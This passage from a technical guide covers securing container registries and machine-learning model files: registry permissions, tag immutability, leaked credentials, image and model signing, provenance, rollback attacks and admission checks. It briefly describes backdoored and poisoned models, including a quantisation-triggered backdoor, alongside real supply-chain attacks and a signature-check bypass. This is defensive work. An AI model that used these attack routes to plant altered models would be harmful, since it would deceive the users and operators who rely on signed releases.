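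A network limit does not stop a program that is already inside the network, and researchers reached the registries at Semmle and Hugging Face from inside. It also works poorly for a company whose build pipeline runs on another company's machines. GitHub's standard build machines, for example, use a large and changing set of addresses, so a rule that admits the company's pipeline also admits other customers' pipelines.

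Authentication stops anonymous users on either side of the firewall, but lets in anyone with a valid password, including a stolen one. Distribution's simplest option, a file of user names and passwords, lets every user in the file pull and push everything. The cluster needs one of these passwords to pull the detector, and an intruder who steals it from the cluster can also use it to replace the detector.

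Distribution relies on a separate authorisation server for finer permissions. When a program tries to push to traffic/detector, the registry rejects the request and returns the permission required. The program sends this and its login to the authorisation server, which returns a signed token listing the actions it allows. For the cluster's account, the token would list only "pull", so the registry would reject the upload. The same check prevents the parking team's build server from overwriting the detector, but it doesn't stop an intruder who has the account authorised to push.

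A registry can also make a tag immutable, so that it rejects any push that would point the tag at a different image, even from an account with push rights. An intruder then has to use a new tag, such as v4, and wait for a person or an automatic updater to adopt it.

Tag immutability would probably have blocked only two of the seven malicious tags in the KICS attack of April 2026. According to Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026), the attackers overwrote five existing tags and created two new ones. Immutability would have protected "v2.1.20" and "v2.1.20-debian". The other three overwritten tags, "latest", "alpine" and "debian", have no version number and presumably move with each release, so the publisher would probably have exempted them. The two new tags, "v2.1.21" and "v2.1.21-debian", had no earlier content to protect.

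McCarthy (2026), in *Checkmarx Supply Chain Attack*, counts all seven as overwritten. He also reports that the automatic updater at Bitwarden, which makes a password manager, subsequently pulled a malicious KICS image, and that the attackers then hijacked one of Bitwarden's own packages.

Logging can shorten an attack, though it doesn't block one. Docker began reviewing the KICS images within about half an hour of the push. The new version had no matching release in the original project, and its build record named a source repository that was one day old. The camera company would benefit from an alarm that goes off whenever an account other than the release pipeline pushes to production, or the pipeline pushes when no release is scheduled. The company should keep the logs where the registry's administrators can't delete them, in case an intruder gets an administrator's account.

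### Dividing the rights

The camera company could keep two repositories, one for development and one for production, and divide the rights like this:

| Account | Development repository | Production repository |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Pull and push | Pull |
| Development build server | Pull and push | None |
| Release pipeline | Pull | Pull and push |
| Test cluster | Pull | None |
| Production cluster | None | Pull |
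| Administrators | Settings and deletion | Settings and deletion |

Only the release pipeline can push to production. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, likewise says that clusters need to pull images but never to push them. An intruder who breaks into the production cluster could still steal the detector and interfere with the running copies, but couldn't use the cluster's login to plant an altered version in the registry.

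The release pipeline should copy images from development to production by digest, since any engineer's account can move a tag in development. The pipeline's configuration needs protection too, because anyone who can edit it can use the pipeline's permissions.

At a company with three engineers, the same person may appear in several rows of the table. Separate accounts still help, because an attacker who steals the password an engineer uses for everyday work can't push to production with it. The drawback is that nobody can fix an urgent bug at night by pushing an image directly from a laptop.

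### The same rules in four registries

Amazon Elastic Container Registry (ECR), Azure Container Registry, Google Artifact Registry and Harbor can all express this division, but their settings differ.

| Registry | Pull and push rights | Protection of existing tags | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon ECR | Policies list the permitted actions for each role and repository | Repository setting | One to five patterns per repository |
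| Azure Container Registry | Separate pull and push roles, with narrower permissions available for single repositories | Lock on a tag, a manifest or a whole repository | Anything left unlocked |
| Google Artifact Registry | Reader and writer roles, for a project or one repository | Repository setting | Setting covers the whole repository |
| Harbor | Roles within a project, and robot accounts for programs | Rules for a project | Tags that no rule matches |

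All four let an account with push rights move a tag unless someone changes the settings. For ECR, the compliance company iCompaas notes that the owner has to turn immutability on.

Until July 2025, immutability in ECR applied to every tag in a repository or to none. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, then announced exceptions in *Amazon ECR now supports exceptions to tag immutability* (2025). Customers can now make production tags immutable while leaving a tag such as "latest" movable, or keep tags movable by default and make only a few immutable. Readers of AWS's *Preventing image tags from being overwritten in Amazon ECR* could easily miss this, because its opening paragraph still rules out exceptions, although the instructions further down explain how to set them.

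Exempting a tag from immutability leaves a gap if a running service depends on that tag. If the camera company makes every tag immutable except "latest" but its cluster pulls "latest", the setting doesn't protect the cameras. Alibaba's registry has this exception built in, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Configure a repository to be immutable*. Wildcard patterns carry a similar risk, since "v3*" would exempt v3 and v30 along with the intended test version.

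Azure uses locks instead. Microsoft's *Lock a container image in an Azure container registry* describes how to block changes to a tag, a digest or a repository. Azure can also lock the registry as a whole, but that lock covers only management operations, such as deleting the registry, so people can still push images.

Azure also keeps the settings of a tag separate from those of the manifest it points to. The camera company would therefore have to lock the tag v3, not just the manifest e3b7, to prevent someone from moving the tag. Locking the whole repository would also block the next release. A more practical option is for the release pipeline to push each version and then immediately lock its tag, although the tag is briefly unlocked between the two steps.

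An administrator with permission to change the settings can undo any of these protections, for example by making an ECR repository mutable again or removing an Azure lock with a command. Permission to delete can also defeat immutability. iCompaas explains that an ECR customer who tags the wrong image has to remove the tag and push again, and an intruder with permission to delete could do the same. The camera company should therefore withhold both permissions from its release pipeline.

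### Leaked credentials

Even if a registry is closed to the public, an attacker can gain write access by logging in with someone else's credentials. These credentials often leak, partly because Kubernetes needs a registry login to pull private images. Engineers put the login in a configuration file, and some upload that file publicly to GitHub.

Aqua Security's *The Ticking Supply Chain Attack Bomb of Exposed Kubernetes Secrets* describes a search for such files. The researchers found 438 records that might contain registry logins, and 203 (46 percent) still worked. Most of the working logins allowed both pulling and pushing. The 64 working Docker Hub logins gave full access to accounts with 2,948 images, which users had pulled 46 million times in total. Another login gave download and limited upload access to an SAP store of more than 95 million artifacts.

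The files contain the password in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. Aqua suspects that some people mistake it for encryption. At their default settings, three popular tools for finding leaked secrets, including Aqua's own Trivy, missed the researchers' samples. Of the 438 passwords, 93 seemed to have been made up by people, and 43 of those were weak, including "password" and "ChangeMe".

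GitGuardian ran a larger search of GitHub and Docker Hub in autumn 2025 and found 2,034 registry credentials, of which 46 percent still worked. It doesn't report how many allowed pushing images. Some had been public since 2022. GitGuardian notes that registry credentials often outlive the clusters they served, and recommends revoking them when the cluster is shut down. In one case, a login token from a public Docker image gave access to a cluster containing registry credentials, which in turn gave access to private images and source code.

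Changing credentials after a break-in works only if the company finds all of them, which Aqua and Checkmarx failed to do.

### How quickly strangers use a leaked key

Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University measured how long a leaked key stays unnoticed. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* reports that they published 300 copies of an ordinary web server image on eight public registries over four months. Each copy contained decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the researchers didn't advertise the images.

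The researchers pushed the first 100 images to Docker Hub. Somebody used one of the AWS keys 7.86 seconds after the push. The median delay was 51 seconds. 
Within five minutes 93 percent of the keys had been used, and within 15 minutes all of them had. Docker Hub's download counter lags by five or six minutes, so an owner watching it would usually have been too late.

Nobody ran the first 100 images; the alarms the researchers had hidden inside to detect this never went off. They think the bots watch a public list of new images, read each manifest, including the build history, to guess which layers contain keys, and download only those layers.

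The bots also treated keys differently depending on their permissions. In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those to run a model. Attackers emptied the accounts behind unrestricted keys, sometimes after waiting for weeks, and the researchers suspect that someone was reselling the keys in the meantime. The attackers spent all of the experiment's credits, about 60 dollars in total.

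Such leaks are common. In November 2025, Flare found 10,456 Docker Hub images that contained secrets. In *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, Flare's researcher Morag (2025) excluded the less serious findings and linked 101 of the remaining 205 accounts to companies. One belonged to the chief software architect of a large national bank. Others belonged to contractors, and the client's security staff don't monitor contractors' personal accounts.

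Secrets often leak when a developer copies a whole project folder into an image, including a settings file that contains passwords. Morag writes that about a quarter of developers removed the exposed secret within a day or two, but that most of them left the key valid. His summary says 75 percent failed to revoke or replace their keys, but the body of the article doesn't explain that figure.

Counts of secrets in container images need checking, because scanners also flag example keys and test data. In *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026), a scanner reported secrets in 76.9 percent of images, but only about 0.3 percent of its detections were plausible credentials. Pagani and Ivanov (2026), in *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, started with 98,816 candidates and confirmed 199 working credentials among the types they could test. Morag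 doesn't report how many of his 10,456 images contained a working key.

Neither the Stony Brook study nor Flare's tested tokens that allow pushing to a registry. The Stony Brook decoys gave access to other services. Flare searched for keys to Amazon's registry, among others, but didn't measure how many of the leaked credentials could push. One of Flare's examples resembles the camera company's problem. A firm that adapts AI models for its customers had leaked a GitHub token that could publish and delete packages and change the firm's build pipelines. Morag points out that an intruder could have used the token to reach customers who install the firm's models, but he doesn't report that anyone did.

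Bots that look for registry tokens will probably find them as quickly as they find AWS keys, though the people who run the bots may have little reason to replace images.

### Credentials that expire

A password that a pipeline stores for years can leak at any time during those years. The cloud registries let a pipeline prove its identity anew for each job:

1. The platform that runs the pipeline gives the job a signed statement of its source repository, branch and workflow.
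2. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider.
3. The provider checks the signature and compares the details with a rule that the company has written, such as "only the release workflow on the main branch".
4. If they match, the provider issues a temporary credential that can push to one repository and expires on its own.

The company no longer has a permanent password to store, copy or forget. A cluster can get a temporary pull credential in a similar way, using what Azure calls a managed identity. AWS's *Amazon ECR Construct Library* shows the equivalent permission on Amazon's system, where an administrator grants a build service's role pull and push rights on a single repository. Harbor's robot accounts are closer to ordinary passwords, but an administrator can limit them to certain actions and give them an expiry date.

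Making credentials expire helps protect against old leaks. In Aqua Security's search, the one credential for Amazon's registry and the nine for Google's had all expired before the researchers found them. That is a small sample, but 45 of the 135 credentials for registries on private domains or addresses still worked. PyPI (2024), the main public index of Python packages, recommended "aggressive expiration dates" for tokens after one of its administrators' tokens leaked.

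Expiry alone doesn't stop the fastest bots. Even the slowest bot in the first Stony Brook round used its key so soon that a one-hour credential would have had at least 45 minutes left. Each build can also leak a new temporary credential. Pagani and Ivanov found images that contained the temporary token of the job that built them. GitLab published such images before the job finished, so anyone watching for new images could extract a token that still worked. Some of the GitHub tokens they found had granted permission to publish packages. Someone who scans the same images a week later finds only expired tokens and may conclude that nothing happened.

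Limiting what a temporary credential can do therefore matters as much as limiting how long it lasts. If the camera company's token can push only new tags to one repository, and only from the company's own network, a bot elsewhere can't use it to replace the detector. The rule in step 3 also has to be narrow, because if it accepts any branch, anyone who can create a branch can get a push credential.

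### The official baseline

*Application Container Security Guide* (Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone, 2017), published by the American standards agency NIST as SP 800-190, recommends encrypting connections to registries, authenticating and recording every push, and letting developers push only to the repositories they are responsible for. For deployments, it advises naming a specific version instead of relying on "latest". A registry fails this baseline if it has no login or lets every user push to every repository.

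NIST lists no later revision of the guide (NIST, 2017), and Chainguard, a company that sells container images, writes that none is planned. Chainguard suggests combining the guide with two newer NIST publications, SP 800-161 Revision 1 on supply-chain risk and SP 800-53 Revision 5, a general catalogue of security controls. In December 2025, NIST also released a draft of version 1.2 of its Secure Software Development Framework, which covers how organisations build software. A company has to consult its registry's documentation for details of immutable tags with exceptions or identities for build jobs.

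### When the intruder controls the pipeline

These controls all check which account is pushing, but not whether the image is the one the company meant to release. Microsoft (2025) describes a team that passed credentials to a container build in a way that left them inside the finished image. Anyone who could pull the image could extract the credentials, which included permission to write to the team's package store. An intruder could have pushed malicious code under the pipeline's account, and users would have had no obvious reason to doubt that the pipeline had built it.

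Better handling of secrets would have prevented that leak, but an intruder may not need to steal credentials. In the elementary-data attack, the project's own release pipeline built and published the malicious version. If someone took over the camera company's pipeline in the same way, the request would come from the permitted network with a fresh credential for the right repository. Tag immutability wouldn't block the request, because it would create a new tag, v4. The registry would accept the altered detector and log it as an ordinary release.

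## Signing container images and model files

Access controls limit who may push to a registry, but they don't let a machine that pulls traffic/detector:v3 check whether the company approved that particular image. A signature makes that check possible. The signer creates the signature from the content with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder approved exactly that content.

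### From digest to signature

Suppose the camera company's release pipeline has just built the original v3 image. Signing and checking it takes five steps:

1. The pipeline hashes the manifest and gets the digest e3b7.
2. It writes the digest into a short statement and signs the statement with the private key.
3. It pushes the signature to the registry as a small artifact linked to e3b7.
4. Before a machine runs the image, a checking program hashes the manifest again, fetches the signature and tests the two against each other with the public key.
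5. The program compares the signer with the signers the company has told it to trust.

The manifest lists the digest of every layer, so one signature over a few hundred bytes covers the model, the serving program and the Linux system underneath.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows why the public key is enough to check a signature but not to create one. The company publishes 3 and 33 as its public key and keeps 7 secret. To sign a digest of 9, it raises 9 to the 7th power and divides by 33. The remainder, 15, is the signature. Anyone can check it by cubing 15 and dividing by 33, which leaves 9 again. An altered image has a different digest, say 4, so the old signature fails. The intruder would need a number whose cube leaves 4 when divided by 33. With numbers this small, a few minutes of trial and error turn up 16. Real keys use a number of more than 600 digits in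 place of 33, and nobody knows a practical way to find the answer without the secret number. Many signing tools instead use mathematics based on elliptic curves, which has the same property.

This is why a signature can safely sit in the same registry as the image, although a checksum can't. Anyone can calculate a new checksum for an altered file. An intruder with push rights but no signing key has only these options:

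| What the intruder does after pushing 19ad | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Leaves the old signature in place | A signature for e3b7 and none for 19ad |
| Attaches the old signature to 19ad | A signed digest that doesn't match the image |
| Signs 19ad with a new key | A correct signature from a signer the company doesn't trust |
| Deletes all signatures | No signature, which fails if the check requires one |
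| Points v3 at an older image that the company signed | A correct signature from the right signer |

The last row is a real weakness, and defending against it takes more than a signature.

The public key, or the name of the trusted signer, must come from somewhere the intruder can't alter. Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions for checking its models, *Model Signature Verification*, download the certificate containing the public key from an NVIDIA server that is part of the service that distributes the models. An intruder who controlled that whole service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, although a customer who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

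### Long-lived keys, Sigstore and the Notary Project

In the oldest arrangement, the company creates one key pair and uses it for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing project backed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), lists three problems with this. Users have to find out whether a public key really belongs to the company. The company has to keep the private key secret without losing it. After a theft, the company also has to persuade everyone to accept a new key, even though an attacker could have sent it. The thief can sign anything with the old key until the programs that check signatures stop trusting it.

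Sigstore replaces the permanent key with a temporary one. In the camera company's pipeline, it would work like this:

1. The signing program, usually Sigstore's Cosign, creates a new pair of keys.
2. The pipeline proves its identity with a signed statement of its repository and workflow, the same kind of statement that can get it a temporary push credential.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the statement and issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity for a short time.
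4. The program signs the image and discards the private key.
5. Rekor, a public log that only accepts additions, records the digest, the signature and the certificate.

A checking program later verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate, compares the identity with the expected one, and confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate and that the log contains the entry. The certificate has expired by then, but the log shows that it was valid during signing.

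The company now has no signing key to store, but it must protect the pipeline's identity, because anyone who can act as the release workflow can get a certificate in its name. Chainguard's *An Introduction to Cosign* says a stolen short-lived key would be "useless". That is how the design is meant to work, but Chainguard later found an exception. *No, not RSA-2048* describes a Sigstore flaw that let someone turn a single stolen login token into permanent signing access.

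The log is meant to expose misuse. If a rogue insider releases a model as if the company had signed it, the log leaves a public entry that the company can find by monitoring it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* claims that this monitoring prevents such releases, but strictly it only helps the company detect them. A company that doesn't monitor the log gains little from it. Log entries also let competitors see when the company signs something and under which identity, though not the model itself. A company that minds this can run a private copy of Sigstore, but it then loses the outside scrutiny.

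The Notary Project's tool, Notation, uses a more traditional method, signing with a private key whose certificate comes from an authority the company chooses, possibly its own. The company can keep the key in a separate key management service, so the pipeline can request signatures without copying the key. The machine that checks signatures holds a trust store, which lists the accepted authorities, and a trust policy, which sets the accepted signers for each repository and how strictly to treat failures. Notary Project (2023) announced the first major release of its specifications in August 2023.

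| | Long-lived key pair | Sigstore with temporary keys | Notary Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signer protects | Private key | Pipeline's or person's identity | Private key behind a certificate |
| The checker trusts | One public key | Fulcio, Rekor and an expected identity | Chosen certificate authorities and signers |
| Public record of signing | None | Rekor | None required |
| Response to a theft | Replace the key on every checking machine | Secure the identity and search the log for false entries | Revoke the certificate and issue another |

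Sigstore suits a company whose build platform can prove each job's identity. A bank with its own certificate authority, or a factory whose cluster has no internet connection, may find the Notary Project easier. Cosign can also sign with a long-lived key, so two companies that use it may face different risks.

### The end of Docker Content Trust

Many guides to container security still recommend Docker Content Trust, which Docker introduced about ten years ago as one of the first ways to check an image's publisher. It runs on Notary v1, an unmaintained server that was a predecessor of the Notary Project. Docker (2025) announced in July 2025 that it would retire Docker Content Trust, which fewer than 0.05 percent of Docker Hub pulls used at the time.

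Docker has since set 8 December 2026 for the full shutdown of the signing service. It scheduled four-hour outages in July and August 2026 so that anyone still using the service would notice in time. Ordinary pulls and pushes never contacted the service and will keep working. Publishers who signed their images with it have to sign them again with Cosign or Notation, because Docker can't do it for them.

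Customers who have Content Trust enabled can get image pulls working again by changing one setting, but this also turns off the signature check. A team in a hurry could easily do that and never add a replacement.

Azure customers have longer to move off Content Trust. Microsoft began phasing it out of its registry in March 2025 and will remove it on 31 March 2028, and it directs customers to the Notary Project instead.

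### When the model is outside the image

If detector.onnx sits in a layer of the application image, the image's signature covers it. A modelcar or a mounted artifact has its own manifest, so it needs a separate signature. The company can sign it with the same tools, but the verifying program has to check both references.

A model in a storage bucket has no manifest in the registry. KServe starts a small helper program that downloads the model before the serving program runs. Kliukovkin (2026), a contributor to KServe, points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that this download happens after the cluster has accepted the workload. Even if the cluster has verified the signature of every image involved, the helper will still fetch whatever the bucket contains.

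The company could write the model's digest into the serving program and sign the program's container image. The signature would then protect the digest, which would protect the model in the bucket. This takes little work for a single model, although every retraining would require a new image.

The container for each of NVIDIA's packaged AI services includes a list of models and downloads the one that suits the hardware. It automatically compares the downloaded files with checksums, but NVIDIA describes verifying the signature as a separate task. The customer finds the model's version in the container's list, downloads the model and its signature, and runs a checking tool by hand.

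### OpenSSF Model Signing

A signature for a model has to cover a folder of files, wherever the folder ends up. The OpenSSF, working with Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, released a tool for this in April 2025, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented the format as a standard in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. For the traffic detector, a signature file might look like this in outline:

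```
detector.sig
  statement
    detector.onnx         sha256:4be1...
    labels.json           sha256:c2d9...
    preprocessing.json    sha256:77a0...
  signature               over the whole statement
  certificate             release pipeline
```

The digest of detector.onnx differs from the model layer's digest, 5d92, because a layer is an archive that wraps the file. The signature is detached (stored in a separate file), so it leaves the model unchanged and can be copied with it from a registry to a bucket to a shared disk. The signer can use Sigstore, a company certificate or a plain key.

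The checking program first verifies the signature on the list, then hashes every file again and compares the results with the list, according to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the tool's package page. The order matters because an intruder could have written an unsigned list to match altered files. A single signature over the whole list also prevents an intruder from mixing files from different versions. If each file had its own signature, an intruder could combine the current detector.onnx with an older labels.json in which the two labels were reversed. Every answer would then be wrong even though both files were genuine.

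A signature protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights but leave out templates and settings, because people expect to edit those. An attacker can then attack through the unsigned files. If the publisher signs the complete bundle and the user checks it at the time of use, that attack fails. These steps also stop the poisoned chat templates described earlier, unless the template was poisoned before the publisher signed it.

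Several large publishers now sign models:

- NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One of its examples is DashCamNet, in ONNX format, a close relative of the traffic detector.
- IBM publishes instructions for checking its Granite models against a named IBM identity, and still calls the feature experimental.
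- Red Hat signs the models it has validated, and the modelcars that contain them, in its build pipeline.
- Google tested automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing data and models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signed each model during upload under the uploader's identity.

Kaggle's method requires no work from the uploader, which is probably the only way to get most models signed. But Kaggle signs late, so it would also sign a model that someone had altered on the developer's laptop before the upload. Sigstore recommends signing inside the training workflow, as soon as the weights exist.

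### Signing the file that runs

Signing early also has a drawback, because people often change a model after training. Someone who downloads a language model to run on an ordinary computer usually gets a quantised GGUF file that a third party made from the developer's weights. The developer's signature covers the original weights, which the user never loads.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face gave enough information to repeat the conversion and get an identical file. Of the 198 that contained weight files, none recorded the software environment used for the conversion. Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published details, they could not reproduce any of the main four-bit files. When they added a compiler setting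 and, for some models, the precise recipe for each block of weights, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors.

A third party that converts a developer's model could sign the converted file, but Liu and Tsai note that a dishonest one could also validly sign a backdoored file. The signature shows only who made the file. Confirming that the file is a faithful copy of the developer's model requires repeating the conversion.

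The camera company avoids this problem because it trains and converts the detector itself. It should sign the final file, after quantisation, and check that same file before use.

### How long does hashing take?

Checking the signature on a short statement takes about as long for a large model as for a small one, but hashing takes longer for larger files. At an assumed 2 gigabytes per second, hashing the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-weight model takes 70 seconds, while hashing the 100-megabyte traffic detector takes 0.05 seconds.

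Published measurements vary widely around that speed. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, with about 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on a processor, depending on the hash function. If those weights took four bytes each, the slowest hash function processed about 0.25 gigabytes per second and would need more than nine minutes to hash 140 gigabytes.

Kliukovkin tested files of exactly this size on a rented machine:

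| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing the 140-gigabyte file afterwards added 1,186 seconds, or 53 percent, about 17 times the 70-second estimate. The disk caused most of the delay, as it read the file at 0.12 gigabytes per second, close to its limit. The 14-gigabyte file fitted in memory, and hashing it afterwards added 13 seconds, a rate of roughly 1 gigabyte per second.

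Hashing the file during the download added almost no time. The file arrived at 0.06 gigabytes per second, so a processor that can hash 2 gigabytes per second would be busy about 3 percent of the time. On a faster network, hashing could take longer than the download. Kliukovkin used a single machine with a slow disk and measured only the hashing, not the signature check or any contact with Sigstore's servers. He also proposed building such checks into KServe.

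Signature checks add even less overhead for images, because a machine that pulls an image already hashes each layer to compare it with the manifest. Checking the signature adds only a few kilobytes of data and one calculation.

Gan and Ghodsi wanted to check a model every time it is loaded, which would also catch changes made on the machine's disk after the download. They moved the hashing to the graphics processor, where the weights have to go anyway, and made it 11 to 269 times faster than on the main processor. The speedup was 11 times for SHA-256, because modern processors have special instructions for it. Their method splits the weights into blocks, hashes the blocks in parallel and combines the results. This gives a different digest from hashing the file in one piece, so the signer and the checker have to agree on the method beforehand.

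### Provenance

A plain signature on the detector shows that the release pipeline approved e3b7, but not what went into it. Provenance is a signed record of how and where someone built an image or model, and what they built it from.

The usual format comes from in-toto, a framework for securing the steps of software production. An in-toto statement attaches a claim to a digest. For the detector, the statement might list:

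```
subject    traffic/detector, sha256:e3b7...
builder    the company's hosted build service
source     detector repository, main branch, commit 91af...
inputs     Python base image sha256:2c58...
           detector.onnx sha256:4be1...
```

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out what such a record should contain and how far to trust it. The first build level requires only that a record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. The third also requires the service to keep the signing key away from the build's own commands, so that a malicious build script can't forge the record. Version 1.2 added separate levels for protecting the source code.

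With provenance, the company can accept only images that the release workflow built from the main branch, which is stricter than accepting any image it has signed. If an engineer built an image on a laptop and signed it with the company's key, the signature would be valid but the image would fail the rule. Someone still has to write that rule or read the provenance record, as Docker's investigators did with the malicious KICS images.

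Provenance is weaker for models than for programs. The record above lists detector.onnx as a finished input and doesn't cover the photographs or training run used to produce it. In 2025, Sigstore described trusted provenance for machine learning as a future step, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) found no efficient way to tie a signed record of the training data to the resulting model. Liu and Tsai add that none of the specifications they examined requires a record of the calibration data, the sample text that guides some kinds of quantisation. There is also no settled way yet to link a model's signature to its other records. In a discussion on the model-signing project's site, the developer ralphbean asked whether the signature should include the hashes of those records, such as provenance and the list of components.

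### Valid signatures on bad models

A signer can approve a bad model by mistake. If the camera company's engineers mislabelled a thousand training photographs, so that the detector mistakes sandwiches for phones, the pipeline would still sign the model. It would also sign a model with a backdoor introduced through the training data. Liu and Tsai mention an attack called Mind the Gap, in which the original weights behave normally and the harmful behaviour appears only after quantisation. Somebody who repeated the quantisation would get an identical file, which would confirm that the publisher had done it honestly but would not reveal the attack.

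An intruder in the pipeline is the more serious case, because the signature then makes the altered model look legitimate. Google (2025) states that signing protects each user of a model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". If the elementary-data pipeline had signed its releases, it would also have signed the malicious one, with the correct identity, a fresh certificate and provenance that named the usual builder.

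Signatures could have helped against part of the Trivy attack. Aqua's release system published version 0.69.4 and could have signed it too. The attackers appear to have pushed 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 directly with stolen credentials, since those versions had no GitHub releases. A user who accepted only images signed by the release workflow would probably have rejected those two, as long as the attackers could no longer run the workflow.

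A company can make this kind of attack harder by using separate systems to build the detector, test it, and sign its digest. The third system signs only after the tests pass and a person approves. An intruder in the build system could still submit an altered model, and a well-made backdoor could pass the tests, but the model would not be signed until someone had looked at the request.

### Putting back an old image

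Suppose version 2 of the detector often mistook a hand on the gearstick for a phone, and the company fixed this in version 3. In a rollback attack, an intruder with push rights but no signing key points the v3 tag at version 2's manifest. The digest and signature checks still pass, because the content is unaltered and the company did sign it. The cameras then run the old version, and innocent drivers get fined again.

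The attack works because the manifest doesn't contain the tag. The signature confirms that the company once approved the old image, but the check doesn't test whether the company still wants to run it. The intruder could also substitute a different product. If the same pipeline signs the parking detector, that model would pass as the traffic detector wherever the check verifies only the signer.

Sigstore's short-lived certificates don't prevent rollback. A certificate only has to be valid at the time of signing, and the log keeps proof of when that was, so a signature from three years ago still passes verification today.

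The Notary Project lets the publisher give each signature an expiry date, which limits how long an outdated image can be used. Tenable's *CVE-2024-23332* describes how someone who controls a registry can serve outdated images, which customers with a "permissive" policy may run even if the signatures have expired. The recommended fix is to use short validity periods, re-sign current images before their signatures expire, and set the policy to "strict". If the camera company signs for 30 days and stops renewing version 2 when it releases version 3, an intruder can bring version 2 back for at most 30 days. The company can shorten this period by revoking the certificate behind the old signature, but that also invalidates everything else signed with it.

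If the job that renews signatures fails and nobody notices, the current version's signature expires too. Under a strict policy, new machines added at rush hour then can't start the service. The permissive setting exists partly for such emergencies.

For models that KServe downloads, Kliukovkin's proposal would check the signer, the signed name and, where available, the version. This would stop the parking detector from replacing the traffic detector, or version 2 from passing as version 3. It would not establish that version 3 is the newest, and he lists freshness as an open question.

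Docker Content Trust protected against old images being passed off as current. It signed the link between a tag and its content, and the update framework underneath it used expiring records to show which link was current. Publishers who replace it with a plain Cosign signature on a digest lose that protection. They can get most of it back by naming the image by digest in the deployment's configuration, but the company then has to guard the configuration file, because anyone who can edit it can still request the old image.

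## Checking signatures before a model runs

A signature can't block an altered image unless a program checks it. Kubernetes doesn't check for signatures by default when it pulls an image. If the camera company signs e3b7 and changes nothing else, its machines will still pull and run the altered image, 19ad.

The company can add a check in two places. An admission controller can examine each new workload before the cluster accepts it, and the serving program can examine the model while loading it.

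### One request through admission control

Suppose the release pipeline asks the cluster to run traffic/detector:v3. The cluster first hands the request to the admission controller, which does the following:

1. It looks up v3 in the registry and gets the digest e3b7.
2. It fetches the signature attached to e3b7 and verifies it.
3. It compares the signer with the company's policy, which might accept only the release workflow on the main branch.
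4. It replaces the tag in the request with the digest.
5. It accepts the request, and the machines pull e3b7.

If an intruder has already moved v3 to 19ad, the controller finds no valid signature in step 2 and refuses the request. The release fails, and the copies already running keep using the original model.

Step 4 matters because a crashed container restarts inside its existing pod, without a new request and so without a new check. If the configuration still said v3 and the pull policy were Always, the restarted container would load whatever v3 pointed to by then. SUSE, a Linux company with its own admission controller, warns about this in its documentation. SUSE's verification function returns the digest of the image it checked, and the policy's author must make sure containers start from that digest. In SUSE's ready-made policy, rewriting the configuration to use the digest is optional.

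It also matters whether the controller rewrites deployments or only pods. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* explains that the project's controller checks both by default, because engineers would be confused if the cluster accepted a deployment and then refused its pods. If the controller writes the digest into the deployment, every pod the deployment creates later will use e3b7, including the twenty extra copies at rush hour. A controller that rewrote only pods would look up v3 again for each new copy, find 19ad and refuse it, leaving the service short of capacity.

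### Looking up the tag twice

In December 2022, Ben Hirschberg of the security company ARMO reported a way to bypass this check in Kyverno, an open-source program that enforces rules on Kubernetes clusters. Kyverno requested the image by its tag twice, once to verify the signature and once to get the digest for the rewritten request. According to ARMO, a malicious registry could answer the first request with a signed image and the second with an unsigned one. Kyverno would then write the unsigned image's digest into the request and approve it.

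Kyverno (2022) traces the flaw to version 1.8.3. The developers released a fixed version, 1.8.5, a week after Hirschberg's report. They also write that accepting only trusted registries would have prevented the attack. That is true if the attacker inserts a proxy, a server that relays requests to the real registry, but not if the attacker has taken over a trusted registry, a case the same notice lists. An intruder with only push rights would have had to move the tag in the short gap between the two requests.

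### Four tools

The table compares four of the tools companies can use for this check. An attestation is a signed statement about an image, such as a provenance record or a test result.

| Tool | What it verifies | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore policy-controller | Cosign signatures and attestations | Kubernetes clusters |
| Kyverno | Cosign and Notary Project signatures, attestations | Kubernetes clusters |
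| Ratify | Cosign and Notary Project signatures, other security metadata | Kubernetes clusters, or as a separate program |
| Google's Binary Authorization | Attestations signed with a key | Google's Kubernetes service, Cloud Run and related products |

Sigstore's controller suits a company that already signs with Cosign, but its developers still describe it as under active development. Newer versions of Cosign can store their output in a new format, in which the controller accepts attestations but not plain signatures. If a company switches to this format without noticing the restriction, its cluster could reject the company's own releases.

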